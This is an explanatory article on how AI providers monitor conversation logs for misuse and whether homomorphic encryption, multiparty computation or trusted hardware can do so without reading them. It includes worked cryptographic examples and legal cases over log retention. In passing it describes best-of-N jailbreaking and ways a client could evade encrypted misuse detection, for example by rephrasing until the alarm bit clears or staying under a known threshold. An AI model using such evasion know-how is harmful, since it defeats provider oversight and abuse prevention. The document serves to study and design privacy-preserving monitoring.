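# Detecting misuse of AI models in encrypted conversation logs: homomorphic encryption, multiparty computation and their limits

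## Why providers monitor conversation logs, and what monitoring exposes

Detecting misuse in encrypted conversation logs means finding signs of abuse in people's conversations with an AI model without the company that runs the model being able to read them. In ordinary monitoring, the company can read every conversation, and access rules and deletion dates limit who actually does.

The provider is the company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Anthropic. It sells access to customers, which are businesses that build the model into their own products or work. Users are the people or software agents that send the requests. Someone typing into ChatGPT at home is a user with no customer in between. The log is the stored sequence of requests and responses, along with data such as the time and the account. In a 2024 email to developers, which the developer Simon Willison quoted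 in *Preview*, Google said that logging to catch abuse was "standard practice across the global AI industry".

### From request to suspended account

Monitoring begins with a classifier, a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of text. Google's *Additional usage policies* for its Gemini models describe automated systems that scan traffic for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

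The exchange then goes into a log. According to OpenAI's documentation for developers, an abuse-monitoring log may hold prompts, responses and derived data such as the classifier's output. OpenAI creates these logs by default for all use of its API (the interface through which a customer's software sends requests). It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. Google keeps the equivalent Gemini data for 55 days. Customers can apply to OpenAI for zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to keep prompts and responses after processing a request. ZDR has exceptions. For example, if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to examine.

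Anthropic keeps chats much longer when its classifiers flag them as violating its rules. It keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so the scores can remain for five years after the text is deleted.

The provider then looks for patterns across requests. Microsoft, for example, considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic and how severe it is. The rule is the function that makes this kind of decision. It can be a simple counter ("more than ten flagged requests in a day") or a language model that reads weeks of someone's history. A rule often covers only a sliding window, the most recent part of the log, such as the last hundred requests or the last seven days. Old requests drop out of the window as new ones arrive. The alarm is the rule's output, or as much of it as the provider is allowed to learn, and can be as small as a single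 bit, yes or no.

When an automated system flags content, a person may review it. At Google, authorised employees assess the flagged content and confirm or correct the automatic decision. Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval and must work from secured workstations. For services hosted in the European Economic Area, Microsoft's reviewers are also located there.

Providers use human reviewers because automated rules make mistakes. Even a low false-positive rate, the share of harmless logs that raise an alarm, can overwhelm a provider with false alarms. In a hypothetical set of a million harmless logs and fifty abusive ones, a rule that catches all fifty with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 1,050 alarms, of which 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers currently sort these alarms by reading the logs. Readable text therefore serves both as the rule's input and as the evidence reviewers use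 to check its output. If an encrypted system replaces only the first use, its designers must still specify what happens after an alarm.

If the reviewer confirms the alarm, the provider acts. Google's listed responses are an email to the customer, temporary limits on use, temporary suspension and, for serious violations, closure of the account.

### Misuse that no single request shows

The case for keeping conversation logs is that a provider would miss some misuse if it scored each request separately and then deleted it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a student or a system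 administrator, but together they begin to look like preparation for a break-in.

However, the company's own security engineer might ask the same questions in the same order, which is one reason such an alarm justifies further investigation but doesn't prove misuse.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a different kind of example, "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly altered versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. It also mentions state-sponsored espionage and data extortion campaigns, which Anthropic says it can detect only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together.

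These examples need very different detection rules. Best-of-N attacks produce a burst of near-identical prompts, which a provider could look for by fingerprinting the text and counting matches. It would need to keep only a few numbers from one prompt to the next. (Google Cloud describes something that sounds similar, automated processing that turns logged prompts into "anonymized shingles". Shingles are short overlapping pieces of text that make near-copies easy to spot.) Houze's example contains no repetition. A rule has to identify the subject of both questions and connect them across conversations, and the first question may look unremarkable until the second arrives. The provider probably needs to keep the text, or a detailed summary of it, since it cannot know in advance which detail will matter.

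Anthropic acted on this in June 2026, when it began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models even from customers who had ZDR, while OpenAI started testing a scheme intended to look for such patterns without giving up ZDR. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that customers would probably dislike the requirement and that the company could lose business over it, which is some evidence of sincerity. But the examples come from the providers themselves, and although they illustrate the gap in single-request checks, they don't show how many attacks a provider would miss if it kept nothing.

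### Who can read a stored log

A log kept for safety can still be read by anyone who can access it or compel its owner to disclose it.

Monitoring exposes conversations first to the provider's own staff. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in Canada spent several days describing scenes of gun violence, and about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the police. The leaders decided against it because, The Standard reports, the account did not meet OpenAI's threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others." OpenAI banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI's chief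 executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police, DW reports.

The case complicates the view that staff access is simply a leak. A dozen people discussed one person's chats, and most readers of the story will wish they had gone further. Every step of the pipeline up to human review worked. The failure was in what people decided to do with what they knew, and no encryption scheme would have changed that decision.

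The same case shows how log data can reach a government. After the shooting, OpenAI volunteered information about the suspect to the Canadian police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a police spokesman confirmed the contact. Providers also expect demands they cannot refuse. The Google email that Willison quotes lists two uses for the logs, detecting abuse and making "required legal or regulatory disclosures".

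There is less evidence about intruders. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) names organised criminal groups and state intelligence services among the adversaries the company defends user data against. This is OpenAI's own account, in a post arguing against handing data to someone else, and it reports no actual theft of logs. The threat is still plausible, given the sensitive things people type into chatbots.

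The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar suits. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the model reproduced their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first declined to order OpenAI to preserve all its logs, but in May 2025 directed it to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

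The order overrode the 30-day limit for a large part of OpenAI's traffic, which shows that a provider's deletion date holds only if nobody with authority orders otherwise. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, explained in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API use. It did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, although OpenAI kept some of the data from the preceding months.

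The plaintiffs wanted to read the logs as well as have them preserved, a dispute described in National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In July 2025 they asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, and the plaintiffs accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to run search terms over the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that related to the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The court reasoned that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the material gave enough protection to users who had voluntarily given OpenAI their conversations.

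Cryptographic monitoring would work much like OpenAI's October offer, in which one side runs a function over the logs and the other receives only the hits. The court held that it had no duty to choose the least intrusive method. National Law Review points out that an opponent can object to such an offer because, if one side controls the search tool and the matching logic, the other cannot check that the results are complete. A provider that receives alarms about logs it cannot read would be in the same position as the plaintiffs.

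Removing names did not solve the problem either. In a motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) say that the sample OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per log. Wang, quoted in the motion, called the data "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Conversations are hard to anonymise because the same words are often both private and informative, and a misuse detector would face the same difficulty.

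In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In their July motion, the publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations and hiding its ability to search the rest. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (Associated Press, 2026). At the start of November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its own users' conversations in a separate case.

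### The alarm without the log

Encryption turns readable data, the plaintext, into a scrambled form, the ciphertext, which can be turned back only with a key, a secret string of digits. Encrypting stored logs protects them from a thief who copies the disks but doesn't get the key. It does little against the other people in the cases above as long as the provider has the key, because staff with access can decrypt the logs and a court can order the company to do so.

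A provider without a key cannot read the log, so the ordinary monitoring pipeline stops at its first step. Three technologies can keep part of it running.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows computation on encrypted data, so a provider could apply a rule to a log without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A customer could supply its log and a provider could supply its detection rule, and the provider would learn nothing about the log except whether the rule raised an alarm.

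A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. The rule runs on plaintext inside that area, so the protection depends on the hardware and its maker.

In November 2025, in the same post that criticized the Times's demand, OpenAI announced long-term plans for encryption that would make ChatGPT messages inaccessible even to OpenAI. The plans also included fully automated detection of safety problems and a small team of reviewers for the most serious cases. The detector and the reviewers would both need material to examine, which raises the question of whether a provider can detect misuse without being able to read the logs.

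## What "without reading the conversations" can mean

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting misuse across many requests "without giving OpenAI personnel access to the underlying content" (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). This wording rules out access by people, but OpenAI's software still processes the conversations, whether they are stored on the customer's servers or OpenAI's. A customer who hears that OpenAI "can't read" its logs could easily assume that this applies to the software too.

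### Staff, software and keys

"Staff cannot read it" is a rule about access, and such rules have exceptions. OpenAI's developer documentation describes one. After giving written notice, OpenAI can make certain models ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and keep that customer's conversations in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. People do not review these logs "unless required by applicable law". That exception would have no effect if nobody could decrypt the logs, so either OpenAI or someone acting at its request must be able to.

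The rule also allows the company's software to process plaintext. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article published soon after the preview, customers should not confuse "our employees can't see it" with "our systems can't see it", because scanning software has to decrypt the data wherever it is stored.

"The company cannot compute on it" is a much stronger claim. Ordinary encryption makes it true if the company has no access to a key. This is too strong for misuse detection, because the company would never get an alarm. HE and MPC are meant to provide something in between, letting the company's software compute on the log without reading it.

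"Nobody can decrypt it" describes data whose key is gone. OpenAI lets business customers encrypt a ChatGPT workspace with keys they manage, and warns that if they stop using those keys the existing data "will remain permanently inaccessible". Thieves and courts then can't read the data, but neither can a customer who wants to open the log to show that an alarm was mistaken. HE would not help, because although a provider could still compute on the ciphertexts, every result would be encrypted under the lost key.

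### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Several questions help clarify what a scheme promises: who sees plaintext and when, who holds the key, who learns whether an alarm was raised, who knows the detection rule, and who can check that the rule was followed.

When a conversation can be read matters as much as who can read it. A server that holds a prompt in memory for a few seconds has access to its text, and so does an employee who searches last month's logs, but people worry about the two for different reasons.

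A provider can also decrypt conversations without holding the key. A customer may store the key in its own account and still authorise the provider's scanning software to decrypt with it many times a day. The customer keeps some control because it can withdraw permission, but until it does, the software processes plaintext.

Alarms vary in how much they contain and who receives them. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told CBINEWS in *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI wants the customer to keep the details of the case while OpenAI keeps the alarm, whereas Anthropic wants enough content to investigate. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a scheme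 that keeps logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends flags directly to the customer.

There are good reasons to keep a rule secret. A user who knows that ten suspicious requests a day will raise an alarm can send nine. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) gives an example from English hospitals, whose funding depended on performance measures. Many hospitals reorganised around the measures, and at the Mid-Staffordshire trust patients were neglected because of the pursuit of financial targets. But a customer who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether it detects malware or the customer's merger plans. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, neither company had disclosed its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe as of early September 2026.

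The customer wants to check that the provider ran only the agreed rule, and the provider wants to check that the rule ran on the whole, genuine log, because a customer that keeps its own log could leave out or invent entries. Neither side can settle this by vouching for itself. Henzinger and colleagues make the same point about hospitals, arguing that if they certified themselves, the public would have little reason to believe the certificates. Anthropic offers eligible organisations "access transparency audit logs". These records can show a customer who looked at its data, but the customer has to trust the company to write them accurately.

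### Four arrangements

OpenAI and Anthropic both let the model process plaintext and protect the stored log afterwards. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* gives the consultancy Convective's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide. According to that reading, when a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling policy selects one, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI cannot decrypt the record with its key alone. To look for a pattern across these records, software must either decrypt them briefly or compute on the ciphertexts using HE or MPC. Both companies appear to rely on decryption.

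In a more radical arrangement, the user's device encrypts the prompt, the provider runs the whole language model on the ciphertext using homomorphic encryption, and the device decrypts the answer. The provider therefore never has any plaintext to copy. However, computing on ciphertext is far slower than computing on plaintext, and a language model already needs an enormous amount of computation for every word.

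A TEE can do the reading instead. Before anyone sends it data, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program the TEE is running. The key holder checks the attestation and then releases the key to that program alone. Apple's Private Cloud Compute works along these lines, and Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* presents it as at least a partial answer to chatbot companies' problem. In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that such methods give stronger and more easily audited guarantees than policy alone, but lists software updates among the difficulties. An attestation covers one exact version of a program, so someone has to inspect each new version before its attestation is meaningful.

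In the remaining arrangement, an independent monitor receives the alarm but never the log. Henzinger and colleagues built protocols for this, in which a party called the system holds the data and the monitor has a rule. In each round of observation, such as a day at a bank, the system sends a single scrambled message. The monitor learns one bit from it, which shows whether the data so far have broken the rule. In one version both sides know the rule, and in the other only the monitor does. For conversation logs, the customer could be the system and the provider the monitor, or an outside auditor could monitor a log that the provider holds.

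| | Model processes plaintext, stored log encrypted | Model runs on ciphertext | TEE does the reading | Independent monitor receives only alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees plaintext, and when? | The provider's servers while answering, and any scanner that later decrypts the log | The user, or the customer if it handles the encryption | The program inside the TEE, while it runs | Whoever keeps the log; never the monitor |
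| Who holds the key? | The customer in the strongest versions, though it may let the provider's software use the key | The user or the customer | The user or customer, who releases it to a program that passes attestation | Whoever keeps the log |
| Who learns the alarm? | Whoever the provider's software reports to: the customer, the provider or both | The key holder | Whoever the program sends it to | The monitor, as one bit per round |
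| Who knows the rule? | The provider | The provider | Its author, and everyone else if the author publishes the code | The monitor alone, or both sides |
| Who can check that the rule was followed? | The provider, unless it admits an auditor | The provider, unless it supplies a mathematical proof | Anyone able to verify the attestation and inspect the code | The monitor, as long as the log's keeper follows the protocol |

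The table describes each arrangement in its simplest form. Designers can combine them, for instance by letting the model process plaintext on ordinary servers and then running the misuse rule inside a TEE.

### Is encrypted monitoring pointless?

An obvious objection applies to any scheme in which the model processes plaintext, which includes everything that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced. Spelled out, it goes like this:

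1. A model has to process a prompt as plaintext in order to answer it.
2. The provider runs the model, so the provider has the plaintext at that moment.
3. Anyone who has plaintext can scan it, copy it and keep it.
4. Encrypting the log afterwards therefore cannot guarantee that the provider doesn't know what is in it.
5. A rule that runs on ciphertext catches no more misuse than the same rule running on plaintext, and it costs more.
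6. So the provider might as well run the rule while it has the plaintext. Encrypted monitoring adds expense and no privacy.

Much of this is right. Axios makes a similar point about encrypted messaging, where the company that carries a message normally has no key to it. A chatbot's provider is one of the two ends of the conversation, so OpenAI can still have something to show the police even if messages are encrypted on their way to it. The claim that a model needs plaintext is false in principle, because a model can run on ciphertext, and a provider that runs a model inside a TEE doesn't necessarily have the plaintext. But when a large model runs on ordinary servers, it does need plaintext, and the provider has it.

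The conclusion is flawed because it treats protection from the provider during processing as the only privacy worth having. It also assumes that the rule can do its work during that processing, which is false of a rule that has to connect requests made a week apart. Gogia told CBINEWS that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information over time. That information forms an archive, which exposes people to threats that a few seconds of processing do not.

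While a model is answering, each conversation is one of a vast number passing through memory, and no one on the provider's staff has a reason to look at it yet. The reason usually comes later, from a news story, a dispute with the customer, or an employee's curiosity about someone they know. The employee can then search the conversations if the provider kept a readable archive, but not if it kept only ciphertext or nothing.

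Similarly, suppose an intruder controls a provider's systems for one day. If the provider keeps no archive, the intruder can copy that day's traffic, but a readable 30-day log also exposes the previous 30 days. Encrypting the log under a key the intruder can't reach reduces the exposure to about a day of traffic, though an intruder who also controls the scanning software may be able to get old records decrypted.

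If a company processes conversations briefly and then deletes them, a court can't obtain the past ones, but it can order the company to keep future ones, as the 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT logs showed. If customers hold the encryption keys, a court would have to compel the customer to make old records readable. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on the customer's servers. Police demands have been a smaller concern so far. Sam Altman told reporters in 2025 that OpenAI received "double digits a year", but that the number was growing.

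(The contrast between processing and storage is less clean than it sounds. OpenAI's documentation allows prompt caching, which saves some of the model's intermediate calculations so that it needn't repeat them, to leave encrypted data on the machines for up to 24 hours. That is still a far poorer target than a month of searchable text.)

So the objection doesn't apply to a provider that is honest now but might later suffer a breach, receive a court order or employ someone nosy. It does apply to a provider that secretly saves every prompt before encrypting the official log, because the customer would see the same ciphertexts and alarms either way. No cryptography applied to the stored log can detect or prevent this copying.

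The reply holds only if the provider actually forgets each conversation, which takes more honesty than cryptographers often assume. They often prove a protocol secure against semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from everything they receive. (A malicious party may also break the protocol.) A provider receives the prompts its model answers, so a semi-honest provider that goes back over them already knows the log, even if the protocol for monitoring the encrypted copy is perfect and reveals nothing more. Contracts, auditors and the difficulty of keeping a large secret among many employees can make forgetting more likely, but a customer relies on the same kinds of protection when a provider promises to delete an ordinary log.

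That is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many customers. OpenAI staff have discussed a user's chats, and the company has been subject to a sweeping preservation order. Encrypted storage would have changed what was available in both cases. For a customer who mainly fears the provider itself, running the model in a TEE or on ciphertext matters much more than encrypting the logs.

### Who receives the alarm

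A provider that computes on a log it can't read still has to learn the result, which is awkward with ordinary HE.

*Oblivious Online Monitoring for Safety LTL Specification via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Banno, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual sequence. A client generates the keys, encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to a server. The server computes on them and sends back an encrypted result, which it can't read but the client can decrypt. In the paper's case study, a patient sends encrypted blood glucose readings, the server checks them against a rule that it keeps private, and the patient learns whether something is wrong. One stated goal is to hide the result from the server, which suits a patient who wants the warning but may not want the server's owner to have it.

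In misuse detection, the client may be the suspect. For example, a front company might buy API access to plan extortion attacks and encrypt its log under its own key. The provider can run its detection rule on the ciphertexts, but the result is an encrypted bit that only the company can decrypt. If the bit is 1, meaning the rule flagged the log, the company can report 0 or not reply.

The client can also use the result to evade the rule, by rephrasing its requests and checking each new result until the bit comes back 0. Some designs would reveal even more. According to *Oblivious Monitoring for Discrete-Time STL via Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2024), one earlier method has the client decrypt intermediate results, carry out steps such as branching on plaintext, and send the re-encrypted results back. The server then avoids some difficult homomorphic operations, but the client gains access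 to the rule. A suspect acting as the client could also falsify the calculation partway through.

If the provider had the key, it could read the alarm, but in ordinary HE the same key also decrypts the log, which defeats the purpose of the scheme. The provider could instead require a mathematical proof that the customer has decrypted the result honestly, and suspend any customer that doesn't supply one. The provider would then get the alarm, although the suspect would still read it first. The customer would also need assurance that the provider had computed only the alarm, because a decrypted 1 looks the same whether it is the alarm or one bit of a password that the provider has picked out of the log.

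Blocking a request is easier than reporting it. Banno and colleagues use a homomorphic operation that selects one of two ciphertexts according to an encrypted bit. A provider running its model on ciphertext could in principle use the same operation to return a refusal if the rule flags the request and the real answer if it doesn't, without learning which one the user received. This could prevent some misuse, but the provider wouldn't learn which users to suspend.

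The delivery problem nearly disappears when the customer is honest and the misuse comes from a user. Suppose a bank holds the key and someone uses a stolen employee login to prepare a break-in. Under ordinary HE, the alarm goes to the bank, whose security team can decrypt the relevant log and see whose login was used. Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one of its reasons for monitoring. It also says many regulated customers told it that any person reviewing a flag had to be one of their own staff, and sending the alarm to the key holder meets that requirement.

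Even so, an honest customer can't always catch misuse. A small app developer may have thousands of users and nobody to investigate alerts. An attacker who spreads requests over accounts at several customers may send each one too little to raise an alarm. And if OpenAI carries out its plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that it can't read them, and only the user holds the key, someone misusing ChatGPT at home will be in the same position as the front company.

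The provider usually can't tell in advance whether a customer is honest. Screening helps, and OpenAI requires prior approval for ZDR, but an approved customer can still misuse the model. The provider therefore has a reason to receive at least a minimal alarm in every case, as OpenAI does under Private Safety Processing. Anthropic does not say in its announcement whether it also receives the flags it sends to customers. If it doesn't, its monitoring will help honest customers but will also let dishonest ones know they have been flagged.

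OpenAI can receive a category and severity because its software works on readable text and can send that label wherever OpenAI chooses. A provider that computes only on ciphertext needs another way to give access to the label without giving access to the log. Threshold decryption is one option, and it splits the key so that several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything. Another is functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of one function and nothing else about the data. *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* presents such a scheme.

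Banno's protocol gives the alarm to the client, and Henzinger and colleagues argue that nobody could modify it to tell the rule's owner the result without also revealing the data. Their own protocols therefore send the alarm straight to the monitor. But these protocols assume that the party holding the data is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol, whereas Banno's tolerates a client that cheats. A provider watching a possible criminal needs both an alarm that reaches the provider and protection against cheating, so neither design is enough.

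## Homomorphic encryption: computing a score on data that stays encrypted

Banno's protocol relies on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In 2009, Craig Gentry published the first scheme that could compute any function on encrypted data. Later schemes can compute a misuse score fairly quickly, but they take much longer to determine whether the score is high enough to raise an alarm.

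### Hiding a number under noise

Most HE schemes rest on a mathematical problem called learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The secret key is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message, the key holder draws a fresh random list of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The key holder then adds the message and a small random error, the noise. All of this arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number, the modulus, as the hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. The ciphertext consists of the random list *a* and the total *b*:

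*b* = *a*·*s* + Δ*m* + *e* (mod *q*)

Here *s* is the secret list, *m* the message, *e* the noise and *q* the modulus. The spacing Δ keeps neighbouring messages far enough apart that the noise doesn't turn one into another.

In a small example, the modulus is 1,000, the spacing is 100 and the secret list is (3, 7), so a message can be any digit from 0 to 9. The key holder decrypts by computing *b* − *a*·*s* and rounding to the nearest hundred.

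| | *a* | *b* | *b* − *a*·*s* | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ciphertext | (412, 85) | 35 | 204 | 2 |
| Second ciphertext | (150, 621) | 100 | 303 | 3 |
| Their sum | (562, 706) | 135 | 507 | 5 |

A server can add the two ciphertexts using only the columns for *a* and *b*, without learning that the plaintexts are 2 and 3 or that their sum is 5.

Without the noise, anyone who knew the messages behind two ciphertexts could solve two equations for the two secret numbers. The noise makes every equation slightly wrong, and the usual methods for solving equations magnify those errors until the answer is useless. (With only two secret numbers, a computer could still try all million possible keys, so real schemes use hundreds or thousands.)

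The noise adds up too. The ciphertexts in the table have noise of 4 and 3, and their sum has noise of 7. Once the total reaches 50, rounding gives the wrong digit. If fresh ciphertexts have noise of at most 4, the server can safely add up to twelve of them.

The key holder can also publish a collection of encryptions of zero, which serves as a public key. Anyone can encrypt a message by adding it to the sum of a random selection of them, but this doesn't let them decrypt the result. A provider's server could therefore answer a request, encrypt the log entry under the customer's public key and delete the plaintext. Since every encryption uses fresh randomness, two identical prompts produce ciphertexts that look unrelated. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the provider from finding a burst of repeated prompts just by comparing stored records.

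### Multiplication and bootstrapping

The server can easily multiply an encrypted number by a number it knows. If it triples every entry of the first ciphertext, it gets an encryption of 6 with noise of 12.

Multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more work. In the example, 204 × 303 = 61,812, and dividing by the spacing of 100 gives about 618, which rounds to 600 and decrypts to 6. The noise has jumped to 18, because each message multiplies the other's noise: 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 18. (The wrap-around at 1,000 adds further noise, which this calculation leaves out.)

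The server can't work out 204 or 303 without the key, but it can multiply the two decryption formulas together as algebra. The result contains products of secret numbers, such as 3 × 7, and the ciphertext grows from three numbers to six. The key holder publishes encryptions of those products in advance, and the server uses them to convert the long ciphertext back to the normal length. Cryptographers call this conversion key switching, and it is one reason multiplying two ciphertexts takes so much more computation than adding them.

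How many multiplications a scheme can handle depends mainly on their depth, the longest chain in which each multiplication uses the previous result. Multiplying eight encrypted numbers one after another takes a chain of seven multiplications, but multiplying them in pairs, then multiplying the results in pairs until one remains, takes a chain of three. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes this limit as a budget of levels. In the scheme it covers, each multiplication uses up one level, and the server can't multiply again when none remain.

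A larger modulus allows more levels because it leaves more room for noise. But it also makes the underlying problem easier to solve unless the secret gets longer, and a longer secret slows every operation.

Another way out is to refresh the ciphertext. The key holder could do that by decrypting the message and encrypting it again, but then the server would have to keep going back to the key holder. Bootstrapping, Gentry's solution, lets the server do it alone:

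1. The key holder publishes an encryption of the secret key.
2. The server treats decryption as one more computation to run on encrypted data, with the encrypted key as an input.
3. The output is a new ciphertext of the same message. Rounding has removed the old noise, and only the noise from the bootstrapping computation itself remains.

The server never has the decryption key in readable form. Bootstrapping works only if a scheme can evaluate its own decryption formula on encrypted data and then do at least one more multiplication before noise makes the result impossible to decrypt.

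### Counts, scores and comparisons

Practical schemes use a variant of the problem called Ring-LWE, which replaces the lists of numbers with polynomials. A ciphertext becomes a pair of polynomials, each with thousands of coefficients. In most schemes, it can hold thousands of messages in separate slots, and one addition or multiplication acts on all the slots at once. A third operation, rotation, shifts the contents of the slots around in a circle.

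*FHECore* (Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues, 2026) lists four main schemes: BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE. They share much of their arithmetic but suit different computations. Most of the abbreviations come from the inventors' initials.

A monitor that counts things, such as the flagged requests in a week, would use BFV or BGV, which add whole numbers without rounding error. The example above is a simplified form of BFV, with the message spaced out above the noise. BGV puts the message below the noise, a difference that affects programming more than monitoring.

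These schemes are much worse at testing whether two encrypted numbers are equal. If messages wrap round at the prime number 65,537, the server can subtract the numbers and raise the difference to the power of 65,536. By Fermat's little theorem, the result is 0 if the numbers match and 1 if they don't. This takes sixteen squarings in a row, so a single comparison uses sixteen levels. A detector for best-of-N jailbreaking, which looks for near-identical prompts, could easily count encrypted matches but would need much more computation to find them.

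CKKS handles fractions, such as a classifier's estimate that a prompt has a 0.37 chance of being malicious. Its answers are approximate because the noise mixes with the number's last digits. Lim and colleagues call it the main HE scheme in modern machine learning, where small errors rarely matter. CKKS offers only addition, multiplication and rotation, so a programmer has to approximate any other function with a polynomial. Bootstrapping in CKKS restores levels but doesn't remove the errors already in the number.

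TFHE works on small values, usually a few bits each, and bootstraps after almost every step. Its advantage is that the bootstrap can look up an answer in a table while it refreshes the ciphertext. The server writes the table into the coefficients of a polynomial, the encrypted value rotates them by a hidden amount, and the server takes the encrypted answer that lands in the first position. If the table has 0 for every value below a threshold and 1 for every value above it, one lookup performs a comparison. The selection operation in Banno's protocol comes from this family. TFHE is less suited to adding up thousands of precise scores, because it has to split larger numbers into small digits and carry between them.

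### Scoring one log

Suppose a provider scores each account's activity over the past day using four counts: requests that a classifier flagged, near-copies of earlier prompts, refusals by the model, and failed logins. The weights are 3, 1, 2 and 1, and a score of 20 or more raises an alarm. An account with counts of 4, 3, 1 and 1 scores 12 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 18, which is too low to raise an alarm. One more flagged request would bring the score to 21.

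The counts are encrypted, but the server knows the weights. If each count has its own ciphertext, the server multiplies each one by its weight and adds the results. It never multiplies two ciphertexts together. The weights add up to 7, so if the noise in each count is at most 4, the noise in the score is at most 28. In this design the server needs to know the weights but the customer doesn't, so the provider can keep its rule secret at little extra cost. (The noise in the result can carry traces of the weights, which the server can cover up by adding more noise before anyone decrypts it.)

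If all four counts sit in the slots of a single ciphertext, the server multiplies by all the weights at once and then uses rotations to add up the slots:

| Step | Contents of the slots, which the server can't see |
|---|---|
| Encrypted counts | 4, 3, 1, 1 |
| Multiply by the weights | 12, 3, 2, 1 |
| Rotate by two and add | 14, 4, 14, 4 |
| Rotate by one and add | 18, 18, 18, 18 |

Each rotation doubles the number of products in the running total, so a classifier with 1,024 features needs only ten rotations. But rotations require key switching, and Lim and colleagues rank them alongside multiplications of two ciphertexts as the most computationally demanding operations after bootstrapping.

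The server can avoid rotations by putting the first count from thousands of accounts into one ciphertext, the second count into another, and so on. It can then score every account at once with four scalings and three additions. Lim and colleagues point out that such batching assumes that several users share a key, or that one user has many inputs. A large customer that holds one key for all its employees fits that assumption, but a provider couldn't batch the logs of two customers with separate keys.

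Comparing the score with 20 is harder than computing it. A scheme that only adds and multiplies can only compute polynomials, so the alarm must be a polynomial in the score. Suppose the score can be any whole number from 0 to 100. The polynomial must equal 1 at the 81 scores from 20 to 100, and 0 at the rest. A polynomial that takes the same value at 81 points without being constant has a degree of at least 81. Each layer of multiplication can at most double the degree, so six layers reach only 64. The comparison therefore needs at least seven layers, while computing the score, with one ciphertext per count, needed none.

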